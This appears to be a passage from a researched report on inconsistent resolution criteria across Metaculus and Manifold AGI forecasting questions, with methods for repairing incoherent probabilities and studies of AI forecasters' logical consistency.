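None of the four platforms appears to make anyone responsible for keeping related AGI questions consistent. Metaculus's rules for accepting questions don't mention duplicates. Its conditional pairs resolve automatically from their parent and child questions, but administrators resolve the main AGI questions one at a time. Users can report conflicting criteria, but Metaculus demands stronger evidence if they first complain after a question has closed.

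RemNi's date ladder on Manifold has the same criteria for every year, so the resolutions should be consistent with each other if one person applies them all, but that person has to be available. For Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI*, the creator planned to poll users every January about the previous year, and to consult moderators if anyone manipulated the results. When the creator was away, another user posted the poll about 2024. If the creator had then returned and run a second poll with a different majority, the market's text didn't specify which poll would count.

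### Changes to the titles and criteria

The weak AGI question was originally called the AGI question. An old copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, defines "an artificial general intelligence" as a system that passes the four tests. By March 2023, the copy on Our World in Data used the term "weakly general AI system" instead. The tests, the rule about a unified system and the resolution rule are worded identically in both copies.

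Metaculus also removed a background paragraph acknowledging that AGI is hard to define and that this definition set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a separate question about human-machine parity. Metaculus doesn't normally use background text to decide results. The edit therefore renamed the event without changing it, and a forecaster who had been following the criteria had no reason to update. Someone who had been forecasting "AGI" in the ordinary sense should have moved to an earlier date, since "weakly general" sounds easier.

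The old title of the weak AGI question may still cause confusion. In August 2025, it appeared in a web address for the general AI question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). Both questions may once have had that title, but web addresses are poor evidence because the weak AGI question has itself appeared under at least two differently worded ones. Either way, a reader who finds an old reference to "the Metaculus AGI question" has to check the tests to identify the question.

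Metaculus's general AI question no longer requires a system to score 75% in every MMLU subject. Ånestrand still quoted this rule in early 2025, in the post *Forecasting AGI*, but Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the question lacks it, so Metaculus probably dropped it between those dates.

Removing a requirement cannot make a composite question harder to satisfy, so a coherent forecaster's probability that it resolves by any given date should have stayed the same or risen. The five years in the *Five Years After AGI* series may also now start slightly earlier. Forecasts made under the old text still count in both the question and the series until forecasters update or withdraw them, or they expire.

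### The three routes to general AI

The general AI question has harder tests than the weak AGI question but a more flexible resolution procedure. According to the rule in Tetraspace's Manifold copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers or a committee vote can each resolve the general AI question, whichever comes first. The weak AGI question also accepts a demonstration or a developers' statement, but its committee votes only if people dispute whether a particular system qualifies. The general AI committee could therefore resolve its question before any system has built the model car or anyone has claimed that one could.

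If a lab announced general AI and stated that the same system can meet the weak AGI criteria, including the one about the Atari game, Metaculus could resolve both questions, so the weak AGI question would not resolve after the general AI one. The limit on SAT exams in the training data would be an obstacle, because few labs could credibly claim to have met it.

The committees depend on the question authors, who sit on them and choose the two AI experts. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) lists its author only as Anthony, presumably Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who co-founded Metaculus. The question can stay open until 2200, when he will not be available. Metaculus appoints Resolution Councils to decide the results of some of its most important questions, and it can replace a council member who is unavailable. The two AGI questions do not provide for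 replacing committee members, though Metaculus would probably do so if needed.

Neither question has resolved, so nobody has tested these procedures. In 2025 and 2026, people disagreed about how close AI had come and who should judge. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, claimed in February 2026 that only the Atari game was left on the weak AGI question. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. Even if he is right about each test, he cited three different models rather than one unified system.

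One trader on the Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 refused to accept the judgement of industry experts because they are "biased". That market relied on experts to decide the outcome, while Metaculus used formal tests, so the two platforms could easily have reached opposite results without either breaking its own rules.

### What "by 2027" means

AdamK clarified in a comment that "by" means "before", so if AGI comes out on 1 July 2027, the answer for 2027 resolves "no" and the one for 2028 resolves "yes". Manifold added an AI-written summary of the clarification to the market's text.

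The clarification changed which prices could contradict each other. Suppose a second market used the same definition of AGI and had these deadlines:

| Second market's deadline | If "by 2027" means by the end of 2027 | If it means before 2027 starts |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | "By 2027" must be at least as likely | The two must be equal |
| Before 2028 | The two must be equal | "By 2027" can be no more likely |

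If "by 2027" stood at 20% and "before 2027" at 10%, the prices would be coherent on the first reading, implying a 10% chance of AGI arriving during 2027, but contradictory on AdamK's reading. AdamK's comment could therefore create a contradiction without either price changing, and traders who missed the comment would not know about it.

AdamK's reading matches an older Metaculus convention. The site's FAQ used to define "by" a date as before the start of that date in Coordinated Universal Time, but it now recommends "before" as clearer. The older convention probably applies to the Metaculus question on whether an AI would pass the silver Turing test "by 2026". If so, a pass during 2026 would not count.

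AdamK's market also requires someone to announce the system's score within six months of its release. If a lab releases a qualifying system in December 2026 and the score comes out the following May, the correct answer for 2027 is "yes". A creator who resolved it "no" on New Year's Day would have to reverse the result. If the score came out eight months after release, the system would never count.

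### When superintelligence wins the poll first

SteveSokolowski's Manifold market is unusual in having a rule for contradictory results. Traders bet on whether six months or fewer will pass between Manifold users declaring AGI and declaring superintelligence. Every month, users vote in one poll on whether weak AGI exists and in another on whether weak superintelligence does. Neither poll defines its term, except that a "weak" system doesn't need to manipulate the physical world. A milestone counts as achieved in the first month when its poll has more "yes" than "no" votes.

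When SteveSokolowski created the market, before the superintelligence polls began in September 2024, a third of respondents thought weak AGI existed. The trend pointed to a majority in February 2025. The possible results are:

| What the polls show | Market resolves |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence wins no more than six months after AGI | Yes |
| Superintelligence wins seven or more months after AGI | No |
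| Superintelligence wins before AGI | Yes |

The outcome in the last row could happen even if every voter is consistent. Suppose 100 people answer the AGI poll, with 48 saying "yes" and 52 saying "no". Only 60 answer the superintelligence poll, and it passes by 31 to 29. If all 31 also said "yes" to AGI, no voter is inconsistent, but Manifold has declared that superintelligence exists and AGI does not. This couldn't happen if the same consistent voters answered both polls, because everyone who voted "yes" on superintelligence would also vote "yes" on AGI.

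Resolving such a case as "yes" is defensible, since a reversal would suggest that users saw little difference between the milestones. But the rule applies even if the AGI poll passes two years after the superintelligence poll. It also makes the price harder to interpret. If traders gave the first row 15% and the last row 5%, the market price would be 20%, but anyone who read that as the chance of a fast take-off would be including the 5% for confused polls.

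SteveSokolowski criticised other AGI markets for relying on criteria that one person chose, and left whether AGI exists to a vote. One person still chose how a contradiction pays out, but this is probably better than leaving the rule undecided, because traders at least know it before they bet.

### Contradictory results from coherent forecasts

The two main Metaculus questions could also resolve in an odd order. Suppose a lab announces a system in November 2030 that passes all the general AI tests, and Metaculus resolves that question. The weak AGI question stays open because nobody has run its Atari test. It could then end in several ways:

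| What happens next | Date for weak AGI |
|---|---|
| The same system passes all the weak AGI tests in 2032 | As early as November 2030 |
| That system fails the SAT rule, and another qualifies in 2033 | 2033 |
| Metaculus gives up on the question | None |

In the first case, Metaculus declares the results in the wrong order, but the dates can still be in the right order because Metaculus can backdate the weak AGI result to the original announcement, or earlier if an older system turns out to qualify. In the second case, the dates are in the wrong order.

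A reversal would lower the scores of forecasters who relied on the usual order. Suppose both questions were yes/no questions with a deadline at the end of 2030. One forecaster gives weak AGI 90% and general AI 60%, and another gives them 50% and 60%. If general AI resolves "yes" and weak AGI resolves "no", the logarithms that determine their scores sum to −2.81 for the first forecaster and −1.20 for the second. The second forecaster does much better, even though their two probabilities look incoherent.

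The second forecaster may have been coherent. Metaculus scores forecasters on the results it declares, so their probabilities should describe those results, including the chance that an outdated test keeps the weak AGI question from resolving. Someone who sees at least a 10% chance of this can coherently put general AI ten percentage points above weak AGI.

Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear. Since April 2023, it has used "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's wording or assumptions have failed. It scores neither kind of question. Metaculus resolved its question on the Loebner silver medal as ambiguous in 2021, but would probably annul it today because the contest has clearly ended.

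Metaculus first looks for a functional equivalent when a source of results becomes obsolete. This policy could help with the chatbot requirement, since the weak AGI question already accepts any test of the Loebner type. The policy gives less reason to waive the *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement, because anyone can still run the game.

The possibility of annulment can make honest forecasts look incoherent too. For example, a forecaster might consider two futures equally likely. In the fast one, general AI arrives in 2029, nobody runs the old tests and Metaculus annuls the weak AGI question. In the slow one, weak AGI arrives in 2032 and general AI in 2035. The forecaster should give general AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. But if they ignore futures in which Metaculus won't score the weak AGI question, they should give weak AGI a 0% chance of arriving by then.

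Questions that measure time from weak AGI would have the same problems. If superintelligence arrives in 2032 and weak AGI is dated to 2033, the gap is minus one year, which is below the gap question's minimum of about a day. Metaculus could resolve the question as below the range, or annul it because it assumes that weak AGI comes first. Another Metaculus question, on the years between the silver Turing test and AGI, has no starting date if nobody ever runs the test. In October 2025 it had 41 forecasters and a median of 1.3 years.

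The effects can also reach other platforms. If Metaculus annulled the general AI question, the creator of the Manifold market on whether it is "too weak" would have no system to judge.

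## Methods for measuring and repairing incoherent forecasts

Readers can adjust a site's probabilities to make them coherent, usually by finding the coherent set closest to the published one. The distance between the two sets also measures how incoherent the published forecasts were.

### The nearest coherent forecast

Suppose a site gives general AI a 40% chance by the end of 2030 and superintelligence a 50% chance by the same date. Unless the question wording leaves a loophole, superintelligence can't be more likely than general AI. Many pairs of probabilities satisfy that condition, so repairing the forecasts requires a rule for choosing one. A common rule is to choose the pair with the smallest sum of squared changes from the original forecasts. Cutting superintelligence to 40% gives a sum of 0.10² = 0.010. Moving both forecasts to 45% gives 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, the smallest sum for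 any coherent pair.

*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which there is exactly one nearest coherent set of beliefs. Different measures of distance can still select different sets. The distance that corresponds to Metaculus's logarithmic scores moves both forecasts to 44.9%, almost the same result as squared distance. But if the forecasts were 1% and 11%, squared distance would give 6% and logarithmic distance 3.4%. The choice of distance therefore matters for early AGI deadlines, which often have probabilities this low.

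Equal weights treat both forecasts as equally reliable. If 1,900 people had forecast general AI and 357 superintelligence, like the crowds on Metaculus's general AI and gap questions, one could weight each squared change by the number of forecasters. Both probabilities would then become:

(1,900 × 40% + 357 × 50%) ÷ 2,257 = 41.6%

Those headcounts exaggerate the difference between the crowds, because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, and only about 60 and 25 forecasts, respectively, carry half of each crowd's weight. Using 60 and 25 instead of the headcounts gives 42.9%.

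All these repairs stop as soon as the contradiction disappears, which leaves the two forecasts equal. If both events have a 45% chance, there is no chance that general AI will exist at the end of 2030 without superintelligence, which hardly anyone believes. Suppose a reader thinks that, if general AI exists by then, there is at least a 20% chance that superintelligence does not. The nearest pair of forecasts consistent with this opinion is 48.8% for general AI and 39.0% for superintelligence. This mild assumption lowers the superintelligence forecast by another six points, more than the original repair did.

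Linked forecasts also need to be repaired all at once. If weak AGI stood at 42% and had to come before the other two, moving those two to 45% would create a new contradiction, because they would be rated more likely than weak AGI. The nearest coherent set has all three at 44%.

The conflict over explosive economic growth shows how much a repair depends on which forecasts it includes. Metaculus's date question gave a 25% chance that a year of 30% growth would occur by the end of 2035, while its question on Caplan's bet gave 15% by January 2043. Repairing these two forecasts with equal weights changes both to 20%. But the date question also implies about 34% by 2043, and including it changes all three to about 25%.

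The published medians and quartiles in the puzzle about weak AGI, general AI and the gap to superintelligence are already coherent, so they need no repair.

### Why a coherent forecast can always score better

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that any incoherent forecast can be repaired by replacing it with a coherent one that scores better in every possible outcome. They also prove that no forecast beats a coherent one in every outcome. Both results hold for any continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe.

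The squared-error penalty, known as the Brier score, is a proper rule. Lower is better, and the penalties for the worked example are:

| By the end of 2030 | Stated forecast (40% and 50%) | Repaired forecast (45% and 45%) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exists | 0.410 | 0.405 | 0.005 |
| General AI only | 0.610 | 0.505 | 0.105 |
| Both exist | 0.610 | 0.605 | 0.005 |

A diagram shows why this works. Its horizontal axis is the probability of general AI, and its vertical axis is the probability of superintelligence. The three possible outcomes are the corners of a triangle, and the coherent forecasts are the points inside it or on its edges. A forecast's penalty is its squared distance from the corner that comes true. The stated forecast lies outside the triangle, and moving it to the nearest point on the triangle brings it closer to all three corners. The penalty therefore falls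 by at least the squared distance moved, which is 0.005 here.

A repair is sure to beat the original forecasts only if the scoring rule is proper and its weights match those used in the repair. If the penalty were the absolute error, the stated and repaired forecasts would tie at 0.9 when neither system arrives and at 1.1 when both do. The 41.6% repair beats the original in every outcome if the score weights the two questions by their numbers of forecasters. With equal weights, its penalty when both systems arrive is 0.683, compared with 0.610 for the original.

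Repairing a forecast doesn't necessarily make it accurate. In two of the three outcomes, the penalty falls by only about 1%. If the true chances were 5% for general AI and 1% for superintelligence, a forecast of 45% for both would be nearly as bad as the original 40% and 50%. The repair can also make one of the two forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with an election example that uses the same 40% and 50%. Applied to AI, if the true chances were 40% and 30%, the general AI forecast was right until the repair moved it to 45%. The total squared error still falls, from 0.040 to 0.025, because the superintelligence forecast improves by more than the general AI forecast worsens.

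The guarantee also holds only if the outcomes follow the assumed logic. If superintelligence resolves "yes" and general AI "no", perhaps because the superintelligence delegates the model car task to another system, the original forecast gets a penalty of 0.410 and the repaired one 0.505. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that repair improves the expected Brier score when the true probabilities obey the assumed rules, but can worsen it when they don't. In this example, repair worsens the expected score if the true chance of superintelligence is more than five percentage points above that of general AI, which seems unlikely.

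### Repairing a crowd's forecasts

On real platforms, many people skip questions and some contradict themselves. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, a 2008 paper by Predd, Osherson and two colleagues, deals with both problems. It builds on the coherent approximation principle, which is to find one coherent set of probabilities that changes the experts' answers as little as possible. A skipped question does not count toward the size of the change. According to *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi introduced the principle in 2006.

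With squared distance, this is the same as averaging the answers to each question and then repairing the averages, weighting each by how many people answered. That gives a principled reason to weight by forecaster numbers, but the method can't recover the opinions of people who didn't answer. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Chloe averaged 45% for general AI by the end of 2032, and Ana alone put superintelligence at 60%. The repair removes the contradiction by setting both forecasts to 49%. If everyone had answered, superintelligence would have been at 28%, so the repaired forecast is still about 20 points too high as a summary of the group. The general AI forecast was a fair summary at 45%, and the repair makes it slightly worse.

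One can also repair each person's answers before combining them. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew 2017) begins with two flu experts. Amira gives a pandemic in 2019 a 50% chance and no pandemic 10%, while Benito gives them 20% and 60%. Repairing by squared distance and taking a plain average gives 50% and 50% in either order, but the order can matter for nested events. In an earlier example, the averages of 40% for general AI and 25% for superintelligence needed no repair, even though one of the two forecasters gave general AI 30% and superintelligence 40%. Repairing that person's answers first changes them to 35% each and the averages to 42.5% and 22.5%, which corrects a mistake that averaging first would hide.

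### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

Incoherent answers may also be a sign that a person was careless or knew little about the subject. Coherence weighting therefore gives more influence to people whose answers are more coherent. Predd, Osherson and their colleagues found that it made group forecasts about sports and economics more accurate, and later studies extended the method to US presidential elections. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* combines coherence weighting with repair for large groups whose members know about different subjects and answer different questions.

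Karvetski and colleagues use a person's answers to several related questions to improve the group's forecast of a single event, in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). An invented example shows how such a method can work:

1. Dana gives general AI by 2035 a 70% chance and "not by 2035" 30%. Eli gives them 40% and 90%.
2. Dana's answers add up to 100%, so they stay the same. Eli's add up to 130%, so the nearest coherent pair is 25% and 75%.
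3. A plain average of the repaired forecasts is 47.5%. If Dana gets three times Eli's weight for being coherent, the average is 58.75%.

The weighting moves the group's forecast by 11 points in this case, more than the repair did. This improves the forecast only if coherent people know more. There is some evidence that they do, since superforecasters (the top 2% in a large geopolitical tournament) also did better on tests of logical coherence.

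Metaculus could try judging individual forecasters by their coherence on its AGI questions, because it can see each person's answers, while outsiders see only the combined forecasts. But most people who forecast the general AI question haven't answered the gap question, so the method couldn't check them for contradictions between the two. It might also penalise the wrong people. A forecaster who gives superintelligence a slightly higher chance than general AI because they have studied the questions' loopholes would look careless.

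### Consistency tests for AI forecasters

AI forecasters are easier to test than people because they will answer any number of related questions. Paleka and colleagues took questions from Metaculus, Manifold and news articles and turned them into groups linked by one of ten kinds of logical relationship. These included an event and its opposite, two wordings of one question, an event that implies another, and a conditional probability. The AI answered each question separately.

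The arbitrage metric, which is the trader's guaranteed profit, can also be used to repair incoherent forecasts. If a forecaster gives general AI a 40% chance and superintelligence 50%, the trader would move both prices to 44.9% and make just over a cent, so the forecasts narrowly fail the test.

The tested models are now old. One of them, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half the tests on an event and its opposite, and about a fifth to a quarter of those on implication. The less consistent models also tended to be less accurate. On the platform questions, the correlation between average violations and Brier scores was 0.62 using the arbitrage metric and 0.85 using a statistical alternative. For conditional probabilities alone, the correlation using the arbitrage metric was 0.92. But the relationship was unreliable for some checks. For an event and its opposite,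 the correlation was 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Better models may be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate.

The researchers tried this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a model several related questions, repairs the answers and returns the repaired forecast for the original question. It made GPT-4o-mini more consistent on the checks it corrected, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. This is compatible with the result of Predd and colleagues, which guarantees a better total score across all the related questions but allows the original question's forecast to get worse. A model can also pass a few consistency checks without forecasting well. For example, if it answers 50% to everything, it never contradicts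 itself about an event and its opposite.

Training a model to forecast well can reduce some kinds of inconsistency and increase others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares a small model before and after such training. Arbitrage violations fell by 67% for pairs of events where one implied the other, but rose by 46% for an event and its opposite.

### Tests from 2026

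More recent experiments suggest that much of the inconsistency comes from asking questions separately. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for related probabilities, first in separate chats and again in a single conversation. In separate chats, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 failed one scenario in 30. The tests were simple and used few scenarios.

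Yuan and colleagues tested whether repair improves accuracy. They gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and had it forecast 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. Another model wrote related questions for each one, such as its opposite and easier or harder versions, and GPT-5.1 forecast those separately. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read all the answers in a group, along with the reasoning behind them, and produce new forecasts. The table compares this smaller model with simpler methods and with versions that lack one component. Negative numbers are improvements on the original forecasts.

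| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in ordering violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −83% |
| Trained model, no training for consistency | −9.7% | −37% |
| Trained model, no related questions | −8.9% | −50% |
| Trained model, no reasoning to read | −2.7% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent forecast | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its answers consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

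Finding the nearest coherent forecast removed every violation and made the forecasts a little more accurate. Telling GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own answers also removed every violation but made the answers less accurate. The trained model did best overall, but most of its gain in accuracy seems to have little to do with coherence. It was about as accurate without any training for consistency, and nearly as accurate when it saw ten forecasts of the same event instead of related questions. Its lead in accuracy over the plain average of ten forecasts was not statistically significant. It needed the reasoning behind the forecasts, which shows why a forecast came out high or low. Metaculus users sometimes explain their forecasts in comments, but a reader who has only two community predictions lacks those explanations and can do little better than average the two.

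### One forecaster for every AGI question

A single AI that answered all the linked AGI questions at the same time would remove the pool effects, but it would have to consider the questions together. In one of Kotawala's examples, four specialist models each estimated the chance that the largest US IPO by an AI start-up in 2026 would come from a particular sector. The sectors covered every possibility, but the four probabilities added up to 250%. An AI that answers each AGI question in a fresh chat could make the same kind of mistake. Links between questions, like those Metaculus gave its bots, may reduce such mistakes without ruling them out.

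A safer method would be to have the AI write perhaps a hundred possible futures. Each would include dates for weak AGI, general AI and superintelligence, along with economic growth and employment afterwards. The AI would give each future a probability, and software would calculate every forecast from the list. The forecasts would then be coherent by construction, as would forecasts calculated from an average of several lists.

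The AI could still misread the questions. If it measured the gap to superintelligence from the arrival of general AI instead of weak AGI, its answers might be perfectly coherent but describe the wrong event. It could also be overconfident. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a forecaster can do well on a benchmark by guessing the winner of an election and answering every other question as if that guess were certain. An AI that assumed general AI would arrive in 2029 and derived its other forecasts from that date would be coherent, but it would leave out most of the uncertainty. The paper also notes that AI forecasters may copy human forecasts. An AI that had read Metaculus's AGI pages might reproduce the crowd's errors in a more coherent set of forecasts.

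Conditional reasoning is a particular worry because the linked AGI questions are largely about what one outcome implies about another. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute around late 2025, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, the institute's researchers thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but they expected gradual improvement and were working on a benchmark to measure this ability better. They also said that telling an AI to adopt the view that AGI will arrive soon doesn't work well, because it raises its estimates on every AI question without really working out the implications. That would be a serious flaw in a program meant to write out a hundred different futures.

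The AI's dates could also all be wrong in the same direction. Top forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Some experts think these misses are correlated and amount to one large error, while others suspect that extrapolating from past trends works badly for AI, though it works well on most subjects. Consistency tests can't settle that dispute, because a forecaster who puts every milestone five years too late can pass them all.
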